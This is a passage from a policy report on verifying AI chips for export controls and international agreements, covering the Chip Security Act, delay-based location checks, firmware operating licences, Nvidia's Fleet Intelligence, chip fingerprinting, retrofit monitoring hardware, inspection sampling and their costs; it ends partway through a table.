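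These options vary greatly in strength. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose author disclaims legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for periodic inspections, not random ones. An owner who knows the date can move chips or bring in substitutes before the inspectors arrive. Rehman also objects that the bill makes a government record of exported chips optional, although such a record could later help verify a treaty. The reporting duty has become weaker too. The House committee's March 2026 text, as Rehman quotes it, says the final rule "includes" a requirement to report chips that fail verification, whereas the June text says it "may include" one.

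The timetable is slow. Commerce would have a year from enactment to impose the basic requirement, compared with 180 days in the bill introduced in May 2025. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, with two for an assessment and up to two more for an optional requirement. The June text also lets Commerce waive the Act if, among other conditions, it finds that the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness.

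The sponsors argue that smuggling undermines the export controls Congress already supports. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the committee's finding that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, along with recent criminal charges over smuggling. He said the bill would protect American industry and limit adversaries' access to computing power. The case became stronger on 1 December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

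The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill. In July 2025, according to Transformer, it and other trade groups called for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and warned that the tracking requirements could be costly and still fail. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics also worry that foreign buyers will distrust tracked chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Beijing has also objected. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) covers its response to the plan to add this bill and two other chip measures to the defense bill.

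The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do what it requires. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own tracking software. The cost doesn't seem prohibitive either. Transformer cites estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each. The concern about foreign trust is harder to dismiss because it depends on what buyers believe about the chips, regardless of what the tracking does.

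The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. As of early December, it was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final defense bill. Her unnamed sources said that the three chip measures had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet published the package, and both chambers still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

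Even if the Act becomes law, it will only help the government find diverted chips, not disable them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and Infobae reports that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would bring US law much closer to the enforcing kind of flexHEG. Congress would also have to exempt processors that can't check a licence, pay to upgrade them or order their owners to switch them off.

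## Adding checks to existing chips by software and firmware

A firmware update could let some old chips check a licence, so a licensing rule like the one Foster plans would not have to switch them all off. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that several ways of governing AI chips may need only new firmware or drivers, since they can use security features the hardware already has. These include location checks, which show roughly where a chip is, signed workload records, which show what it computed, and operating licences, which let a regulator decide whether it keeps running.

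### Locating a chip by signal delay

The location check is the simplest of these upgrades, and it is the "ping" that the Chip Security Act would accept. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this took. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second and have to cover the distance twice, so:

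maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km through optical fibre, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Such a reply to a landmark in Singapore could show that the chip isn't in mainland China, whose nearest point is more than 2,000 km away. Signals travel about 50 per cent faster through air than through fibre, so a cautious inspector might use a limit of 1,500 km. The real distance is usually well below either figure, because cables take detours and the equipment needs time to respond.

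An owner can delay the chip's reply but can't make it arrive before the signal has had time to travel. A short delay therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, while a long one may mean that the chip is far away or just has a slow connection.

Precision depends mostly on how close the nearest landmark is, as Alpay and Alpay found in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026). In one test on a rented machine, 30 landmarks responded and the tightest limit was 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Mumbai but could not distinguish the claimed site in Sofia from a false one in Reykjavik. They then had 169 probes around the world time their connections to a machine with a Blackwell B200 chip. After discarding one physically impossible reading, they placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. They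 could place a machine with a much older V100 only within 270 km, because it had no usable probe as close. These tests timed each machine's network connection, not a signed reply from its AI chip, so they show how precise the method can be but not that a particular chip was at the site.

Locating a chip to within 44 km is enough for export controls, which mainly depend on the country a chip is in. It is less useful for a cap on cluster size, because a circle of that radius can contain all of a city's data centers, and an inspector couldn't tell whether 10,000 chips were in one building or ten.

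Location checks are cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, the chips already have the communication hardware they need, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found ping checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, and concluded that the best system would probably combine ping checks with a small number of inspections.

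Inspections are needed partly because chips that are not running cannot respond to delay checks. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This gap is large because many chips have been sold but not yet installed. A chip that does not respond may be in a crate, broken or in another country. If 2 per cent of a million registered chips were not responding at any one time, inspectors would have 20,000 cases to explain and could visit only a sample.

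### Signed records of a chip's work

To reduce unverified compute, an upgrade has to show what a chip did. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and supports attestation. Petrie and Aarne describe companies, such as EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, that are using this feature to document how a developer trained a model. Keys built into the CPU and the AI chip sign both a temporary session key and a record of the software present at the start. The session key then signs any code or data the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs can compare them with the signatures to check that the run happened as claimed.

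The auditor in this version sees the developer's code and data, which rival companies or states would rarely allow. An automated version would run the check inside the protected environment and release only a signed certificate that the work passed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could write their training code through an interface that blocks forbidden jobs, or that a program could scan the code and usage data to infer what kind of job it was. They also suggest that a developer could make a specific claim about why a job was compliant, so that the program had to test only that claim.

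Scale has been a problem because a frontier training run uses thousands of servers, and in April 2025 Nvidia's early version of the necessary software worked only within one. Intel now lists the H100 and B200 as supporting attestation of several chips together, but that support may not extend across servers.

Even perfect records would only cover the work that the owner chose to record. Suppose a company has 1,000 registered H100s, which provide 90,000 chip-days over 90 days, and its signed records account for 60,000. If the other 30,000 went into a secret training run at 40 per cent utilization, the run would use about 10^24 FLOP, the strictest limit in the proposed treaties. The company might say that the chips were idle during that time, and an auditor couldn't disprove this without a separate measure of how long each chip had been running.

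### Operating licences

Offline licensing provides such a measure and also lets a regulator stop the chip. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out a minimal version for chips already in use. A licence is a small file, signed by the regulator, that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles, the basic ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can request the file by email and load it by hand. The firmware then works as follows:

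1. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with its own identity number, a valid signature and a licence number higher than any it has used before.
2. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter. If it doesn't, it refuses to compute.
3. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The design depends on several hardware features, which Petrie ranks by importance:

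| Feature | Purpose | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Rejects altered firmware and older versions that lack the licence check | High |
| Permanent memory that is hard to alter | Stores the chip's identity and the licences it has used | High, unless the chip requests a new licence every time it starts |
| Attestation of firmware version and licence use | Shows the regulator that the owner installed the update and isn't stockpiling licences | Medium |
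| Several usage meters | Makes tampering with any one of them detectable | Medium |
| Tamper evidence or protection | Reveals or punishes physical attacks | Medium |

Petrie's evidence that the H100 has the two most important features comes from Nvidia's product brief for one version of the chip. The brief says that a security component checks the firmware before the chip starts and provides rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip must also have secure permanent memory to store the oldest firmware version it will accept. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of that memory is free. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* is consistent with rollback protection, since it says that users of its Secure AI features can't return from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier.

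Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that deployment to new and existing chips could take a year in the best case. He thought this would probably be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between types of computation. Such schemes can still fail. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the mining limit from one of its cards. Petrie warns that licensing carries a similar risk, because a chip could keep running a flawed but properly signed version of the firmware indefinitely if its owner refused the correction.

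The amount of free memory affects how quickly a regulator could stop a chip. Petrie thinks there may be only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If a chip could record 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last at least 18 days. His sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which an H100 would use in about six days near its top speed. Restarts make the shortage worse, because the chip loses what remains of a licence when it powers off.

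Longer licences would let a chip owner do more computation after leaving an agreement. If the owner of a million H100s left just after loading six-day licences, the chips would complete about 2 × 10^26 FLOP before stopping, a fifth of a 10^27 FLOP run. With 18-day licences, they would complete about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and more if the owner had saved unused licences. A state that had openly left could also attack the chips physically. Petrie expects such attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips, but he does not claim that the design would withstand them. Licences on old chips would therefore slow a state's breakout but might not prevent it.

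Licences could also penalise owners for withholding information, because a chip stops working if it can't obtain a licence, whereas it keeps working if it doesn't respond to a location check. Regulators could use this to address the gap in workload records. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a chip's licence only if auditors have evidence that its recent work followed the rules. In the earlier example, the company would have to explain any of the 30,000 unrecorded chip-days that appeared on its meters.

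None of this affects a chip whose owner never installs the update. Petrie would prefer governments to require the update by law. Otherwise, governments could make it a condition of easier export approval for future purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives work on companies that expect to keep buying from Nvidia, but not on smugglers' customers, who have no warranty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accordingly treats firmware features as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, alongside export controls.

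### What each generation can support

Nvidia's Ampere chips date from 2020, Hopper chips from 2022 and Blackwell chips from 2024. Public documents suggest the following differences:

| | Ampere (such as the A100) | Hopper (such as the H100) | Blackwell (such as the B200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check with a signed reply | Uncertain; Nvidia was exploring support in late 2025 | Feasible with existing attestation | Feasible; Nvidia planned to start here |
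| Signed workload records | No chip on Intel's list | H100 on Intel's list | B200 on Intel's list |
| Operating licences | Not established | H100 appears to have the essential features | Plausible, but Petrie examined only the H100 |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Not on the supported list | Monitoring without attestation | Monitoring with attestation |

A regulator could plausibly require all three upgrades on Hopper and Blackwell chips, after testing whether Blackwell chips meet the licensing design's requirements. For Ampere chips, an agreement would have to rely more on inspection or retirement. The table covers only Nvidia. Google, Amazon and Huawei would have to prepare updates for their own chips. An inspector can't write these updates because Secure Boot rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature.

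The last row of the table reflects Nvidia's choices as well as what the hardware can do. An H100 can attest to its state in Nvidia's protected mode, called Confidential Computing. But according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide, Fleet Intelligence offers attestation for systems running outside that mode, and only on Blackwell and newer chips.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring large numbers of chips, is the closest thing to these upgrades in commercial use. Nvidia introduced it in December 2025 and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. On each server, the customer installs a small open-source program that sends data on the chips' health, use and configuration to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says the program can read data but can't change the server's settings. The service does not certify what a customer's software computed, but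 on Blackwell and newer chips it also compares signed measurements of each chip's configuration with the expected values, daily or on request.

The service can help establish where chips are. According to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, the software Nvidia was developing in late 2025 estimated location from signal delays to the company's servers, with roughly the precision of ordinary internet geolocation. However, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs reported that the software could not disable chips and doubted that an opt-in service would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline it.

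Nvidia has since made the service less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. A requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November goes further and applies to neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify which chips these companies have, and where those chips are, for US Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery.

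The announcement left out much of what would determine how well this works. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how the audits would verify locations. Nvidia also disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The obvious penalty is to stop selling them chips, which would seriously threaten a neocloud that wanted to grow but do little to deter a shell company that planned to disappear.

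Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 data center chips in November 2026. That is about 1.4 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips it had shipped outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of what it had shipped a year later. If all 100,000 were Blackwell chips, each equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, they would make up about 0.5 per cent of the 53 million H100-equivalents expected worldwide by the end of 2026. The new duty will increase the number of chips covered, but it does not apply to the five American technology companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

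### Identifying a chip without its key

An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could have another device answer the chip's location checks. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) note that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Computing system to resist advanced attackers with physical access. They propose identifying a chip by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model.

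The program makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the units reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. To stop an owner from replaying an old result, each test uses a different seed, a number that changes the delays in the race and therefore the result. Someone the inspectors trust first records each chip's results for many seeds. The inspectors later send one of those seeds and compare the new result with the stored one.

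Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. They used eight of each set of ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. Using a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5). When they took the better match of two runs, accuracy was 100 per cent (98.5 to 100).

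These are good results for a small sample, but 24 chips form only 276 pairs. Anyone running a register of millions of chips would need to know how often one chip could pass for another, and this experiment is too small to measure a rare error. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still have to test whether fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use. Alpay and Alpay found that a different kind of fingerprint stayed stable during six hours of heavy load, but they distinguished chips from two product lines, which is easier than telling two H200s apart.

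Timing is a harder problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the signal delays in a location check are measured in milliseconds. If an owner could make the program run 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide an extra 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise that the program's running time must be consistent and hard to shorten. They also acknowledge that they have not ruled out an attacker simulating a chip's answers.

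The plan is to record fingerprints before sale, which is no longer possible for chips already in use. Inspectors could instead record them during the census, when they can see which chip produces each fingerprint. With eight runs per seed, as in the experiment, recording enough seeds for weekly checks over five years would take about 1.7 hours per chip. That amount of computing time is manageable, and sending people to every site would cost more.

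### The dispute over backdoors

China objects to this kind of monitoring. Its main cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that verification features could give the US government hidden access to the chips, as Tom's Hardware and TRT World report. Nvidia denies that its hardware contains backdoors and says that customers install the monitoring software themselves and can inspect its code.

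American supporters of location checks make a similar argument. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, rejects comparisons with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to read private messages. The US government abandoned the device after a fierce backlash. The group points out that the Chip Security Act explicitly forbids such backdoors. A delay check doesn't need one, because the landmark only has to receive a signed reply and time it.

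Nvidia's answer is fairly convincing for Fleet Intelligence, since outsiders can read the program's code and the program cannot stop a chip. But the same answer would not apply to operating licenses, whose purpose is to let someone other than the owner stop the chip. A Chinese company would have good reason to refuse an update that let the US government shut down its data center by withholding a license.

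Petrie suggests that several regulators could share control, as with a flexHEG, for instance by requiring signatures from two-thirds of an approved list. But the chip stores the regulators' public keys in firmware that Nvidia signs, so anyone who controlled Nvidia's signing key could issue an update with a different list, and Nvidia is subject to US law. The United States would have the same problem with Huawei's chips, because it would have to trust firmware from a Chinese company running on a design that outsiders can't fully examine.

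## Adding guarantee hardware to existing servers

A separate device can reduce this dependence on the chip's maker if rival states design it together and inspect its production. Petrie and Aarne think such retrofits may be especially important for countries that can't buy the newest Nvidia chips, since an agreement might have to cover those countries' old chips at short notice.

### Four places to attach a device

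| Device | What it sees | Can it block a job? | How an owner could get around it | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in guarantee processor | The AI chip's memory | Not by itself | Unplug it or feed it false data | Server operator, and Nvidia if the chip runs in protected mode |
| Replacement network card | Traffic between servers | Yes, if the job needs several servers | Add another card beside it | Server operator and card maker |
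| Replacement management module | Power use, and possibly memory | Probably, by switching the server off | Feed it false readings | Server operator and server maker |
| External power monitor | Electricity use | No | Run the chip from another supply | Server operator |

The plug-in processor would use PCIe, the standard connector for cards and drives. Each tray of an NVL72 has eight PCIe slots for drives, and some may be free. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read an AI chip's memory directly, so the processor could take snapshots at random moments and recompute a sample of the chip's work. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to match one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. But the data passes through several other components on its way to the processor, and a skilled owner could alter one of them to return false readings. As of April 2025, Nvidia's Confidential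 Computing mode also blocked these direct reads.

Replacing the network card puts the device on a path that large jobs have to use. Modern cards carry up to 100 gigabytes per second and contain their own processors and encryption hardware. Amazon fits its own cards to NVL72 systems, so the swap is commercially practical, but Amazon both designs the cards and runs the data centers. Other large cloud companies have built their own systems for configuring and encrypting their networks, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing them to be costly.

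The management module is the small computer that operators use to monitor a server and switch it on or off. Many newer servers have a removable one built to a common standard, which makes it fairly easy to replace without slowing the AI chips. But the chips' data doesn't pass through it, so an owner can feed false information to it more easily than to a network card.

A power monitor is the least intrusive option, and an owner can't easily falsify its readings without altering the wiring. But power use is only a rough guide to computation. Baker and colleagues note that an AI chip's utilization can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job, the hardware and the code. If a monitor's estimate for 100,000 H100s were 5 per cent too low, the owner could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as GPT-4's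 training took.

### A training job seen from the network card

Consider a developer who trains a model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 2,000 servers with eight H100s each. Inspectors have replaced the cards that connect the servers to one another. In each server, the job runs as follows:

1. Code and training text arrive from storage over a separate network. The new cards don't see this traffic.
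2. Each chip processes its share of the text, using the copy of the model in its own memory. This data stays inside the server.
3. The eight chips exchange partial results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between nearby chips. This also stays inside the server.
4. The servers combine their gradients, which are the corrections that each proposes to the model. At two bytes per parameter, a full set is 140 GB, and it passes through the new cards.
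5. The chips apply the corrections and begin the next step. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the model over the storage network, again out of the cards' sight.

The cards can therefore show which servers are working together, how often they exchange gradients and roughly how large the model is. They can't show what text the model was trained on unless they read the chips' memory. Most of the data movement is also hidden from them. An H100 can read about 3,000 GB per second from its memory and move 900 over NVLink, but its path to the wider network carries only 128.

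Even the visible traffic is hard to check. At 100 GB per second, a card would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a way to prove from such samples that a cluster ran only the code its owner declared. If the chips encrypt their data before it reaches the card, the samples are useless unless the card has the key.

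The card could instead encrypt traffic between servers. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the operator declares which servers need to communicate, and each card sends its temporary key only to the cards on an approved list. Servers outside the list couldn't read the data they receive. This could enforce a cap on cluster size, which location checks are too imprecise to do. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing power equal to about 0.5 per cent of an H100, compared with 3 per cent for NVLink traffic and 11 per cent for memory traffic.

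A job that fits inside one server does not need to use its network card. Eight H100s at 40 per cent utilization could perform only about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, but an NVL72 uses NVLink to connect 72 Blackwell chips, which together are equivalent to about 180 H100s. One such system could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 160 days, or do 10^23 FLOP of further training on a stolen model in 16 days, without sending any gradients through a network card. Monitoring network cards would therefore work well for an agreement about very large training runs, but not for the strictest limits in existing proposals. Monitoring NVLink would be much harder, because it is proprietary and several times faster.

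### Seals, cameras and casings

All of these devices need protection from the server's owner. The quickest method, borrowed from nuclear inspections, is to seal server cases and unused ports and point cameras at the racks. Data centers usually have cameras already, but inspectors would want tamper-evident ones they could check on site. People have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat seals across much of a data center without being noticed.

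Random checks make large-scale tampering risky. Suppose an owner opens 1 per cent of the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 H100s, and inspectors examine 300 seals at random. If they recognise every broken seal, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half, the chance is 78 per cent. The tampering would give the owner unrestricted use of 1,000 chips, which is few for a race between states but above the example limit of 880 for a particular dangerous capability.

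Slowing breakout would require a tamper-responsive casing, because seals don't slow it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding capacitors that destroy a chip with a surge of voltage when sensors detect an intrusion. The sensors need a battery to keep working if the owner cuts the power. False alarms would be expensive. If they destroyed one server in 1,000 each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 12 or 13 servers, worth about $3 million at $30,000 per chip.

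A less drastic design derives a secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the casing, so that cutting the mesh destroys the key. It needs no battery, but reading the mesh may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop an attack. The key could also encrypt firmware that the chip needs, so that the chip can't run without the key. But an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy could use it on every chip.

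Heat makes any casing harder to design. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so a casing around an air-cooled server needs openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but blocks a straight path for tools. In a liquid-cooled server, pipes could pass through the casing, or the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and transfer its heat at the casing wall.

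Maintenance may be the bigger problem. At the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 training run, 100,000 chips would have about 54 interruptions a day. Many would not require anyone to open a server, but even ten openings a day would keep inspectors busy replacing seals and watching repairs. Spare chips inside the casing would let a server keep running after a few failures. This is easier with an NVL72, whose chips connect through central switches, than with Google's TPUs. TPUs are wired in a grid, so one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

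Owners will also worry that the devices are spying on them. Besides checking a sample of the devices against the published design, they could keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data inspectors take away, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

### Factory recall or work on site

Recalling servers to a factory would allow more ambitious changes, such as bonding a protective mesh to a circuit board. A factory can also have better equipment for checking that a chip is genuine, and a few factories are easier to supervise than hundreds of data centers. But servers could be stolen or swapped on the way there or back. A state might also refuse to send its best chips to a factory in a rival's territory.

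On-site work keeps the chips at their registered locations and lets both sides watch. It best suits simple tasks such as swapping a card or module, closing the case and applying seals. However, the added devices must be shipped to the site, and someone could alter them on the way. Petrie and Aarne warn that adding hardware after manufacture may require extra supply-chain security for this reason. Inspectors would need to seal the shipments and test the devices again on arrival.

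Upgrading on site would cause much less downtime than a recall. A $30,000 chip that lasts four years costs its owner about $21 a day, so a four-week recall would waste about $575 per chip, or 1.9 per cent of the purchase price. One day of work on site would waste less than 0.1 per cent. If a team needed four hours per server, 50 teams could upgrade 100,000 chips in about 125 working days, or a million chips in about five years.

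### Prototypes and readiness

There is little published evidence from working hardware. Petrie and Aarne's report mentions a power-measuring prototype but gives no accuracy figures for it. The report also describes a prototype casing that detects intruders by measuring how radio waves travel inside it. As of April 2025, researchers had tested the casing only with metal probes, so it was unclear whether it would detect a plastic or glass tool. Amazon's network cards are the most mature relevant hardware, and Petrie and colleagues report that the company was also working on custom cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers. But Amazon's cards protect a data center from outsiders and customers from one another, whereas a guarantee device has to resist the data center's owner, who can spend months working on it in private.

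Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals and casings would take 2 to 10 person-years and that the results could be ready to deploy in one to three years. Their full plan combines a tamper-evident casing, a guarantee processor in the network card and software that checks a job automatically. Their estimates for these parts total roughly 40 to 90 person-years before final integration. They put the total cost at $10 million to $100 million and think deployment could follow in two to four years if the device is easy to integrate with current servers. If it isn't, deployment will have to wait until chip designers build the hardware in. Funding has been near the bottom of that cost range. Besides the $4.1 million in grants from 2024, Baker and colleagues cite $2 million to $10 million expected from Longview Philanthropy, some of it for other kinds of hardware.

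An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), proposes a similar combination of single-purpose verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified. It finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, verifying compliance with rules on data center AI appears possible within a few years, given serious effort.

Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent layers of verification:

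- security features inside AI chips
- devices that monitor network traffic
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They believe that each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself, but expect that owners could get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, although nobody knows how reliable they would be. These human layers also reinforce the hardware, because a state that wanted to defeat thousands of network cards would need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the plan.

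Inspectors could use sensors to estimate how much work the chips did, but not to check whether the developer described that work honestly. They would therefore also need to rerun random segments of the declared training job on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. A developer might still splice two separate runs together and present them as one. The only discrepancy would be at the join, which a random sample would probably miss, so inspectors would also need a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

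Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheat will look for the easiest way to evade it. A retrofit programme, for instance, does not cover undeclared compute.

### What it would cost for 100,000 chips

As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent to satisfy regulations and 20 per cent with high-level support. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, based on a 2023 source. At that price 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, which gives these budgets:

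| Tolerance | Total | Per chip | Per eight-chip server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2% | $30–60 million | $300–600 | $2,400–4,800 |
| 5% | $150 million | $1,500 | $12,000 |
| 20% | $600 million | $6,000 | $48,000 |

The 2024 proof of concept cost less than $5,000 a unit. One unit per server would add at most about 2 per cent to the cost of the chips, but one per chip could add 17 per cent. These percentages are somewhat cautious because they are based on the cost of the chips alone, without buildings and other equipment.

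The next table compares three possible upgrades, using round numbers for illustration. It assumes a $1,000 management module for each server or a $1,500 network card for each chip. Seals and a simple casing cost $2,000 per server, and labour costs $800.

| Cost per chip | Management module, on site | Network card, on site | Network card, by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | $125 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
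| Seals and casing | $250 | $250 | $250 |
| Labour | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Downtime | $21 | $21 | $575 |
| **Total** | **$496** | **$1,871** | **$2,425** |
| Share of $30,000 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 8.1% |
| For 100,000 chips | $50 million | $187 million | $243 million |

On these assumptions, the management module costs no more than developers would ordinarily accept to satisfy a regulation. The network card costs slightly more than that, so it would need stronger political support or a subsidy. The table leaves out shipping, inspectors' salaries and development. If development cost $100 million, it would add $1,000 per chip if 100,000 chips were upgraded, or $100 per chip if a million were.

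Old chips are also worth less than their owners paid for them. If new capacity costs $12,000 per H100-equivalent, as in the earlier example of an owner's choice, the network card upgrade costs 16 per cent as much as replacing the chip. That is close to the limit even with high-level support.

### Which chips to upgrade

An upgrade is worth buying if it costs less than new capacity to do the work the chip has left. In the same example, a year of new H100 capacity costs $3,000, so the $1,871 upgrade pays for itself on an H100 with at least seven or eight months of useful life left. A B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so three months is enough. An A100 does only about 0.3 times the work of an H100, so it would need more than two years, which many A100s may not have.

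Upgrading newer chips is much cheaper than replacing them. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Upgrading them with network cards would cost about $7.5 billion on the assumptions above.

The best candidates are H100s and similar chips in large clusters, where the new cards can monitor most of the traffic between servers and a team can upgrade many machines in one visit. Securing Blackwell chips would be more valuable, but in an NVL72 the network card can't monitor traffic among the system's 72 chips. Those systems would need a casing around the rack and a device that reads the chips' memory, or an agreement that allows jobs of up to 72 chips. Scattered gaming cards aren't worth upgrading, since visiting and sealing each machine would cost too much for the computing power it contains.

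## Inspecting, confining or retiring chips that are not upgraded

Many registered chips will never get a new network card or a casing. An old A100 may have too little working life left to justify the cost of an upgrade, and some owners will refuse. Governments can still inspect these chips, confine them to monitored sites, or pay to take them out of use.

### What inspectors check

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie propose random site visits. For a registered chip without a flexHEG, inspectors would check that the registered owner still controls it and that it isn't part of a powerful unregistered cluster. They would also search data centers for unregistered clusters. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing data centers with their design plans, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities. This could reveal a hidden room full of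 chips.

For all of this, inspectors need only the register, a way to confirm each chip's identity and a view of the cabling. They don't need to see models, code or customer data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes protecting trade secrets further by limiting visits to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks.

An inspection visit can show who has a chip and what it is connected to at the time, but not what it computed earlier. Aarne and Petrie suggest covering the time between visits with tamper-resistant cameras, placed to show if a chip is moved but reveal nothing about its computations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use, but warns that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring.

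### How many chips to check

Suppose a fraction f of the registered chips is missing or altered. One random check misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and n checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n, so:

probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For 95 per cent confidence, n has to be roughly 3 divided by f:

| Missing or altered | Number in a register of 1 million | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
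|---|---|---|---|
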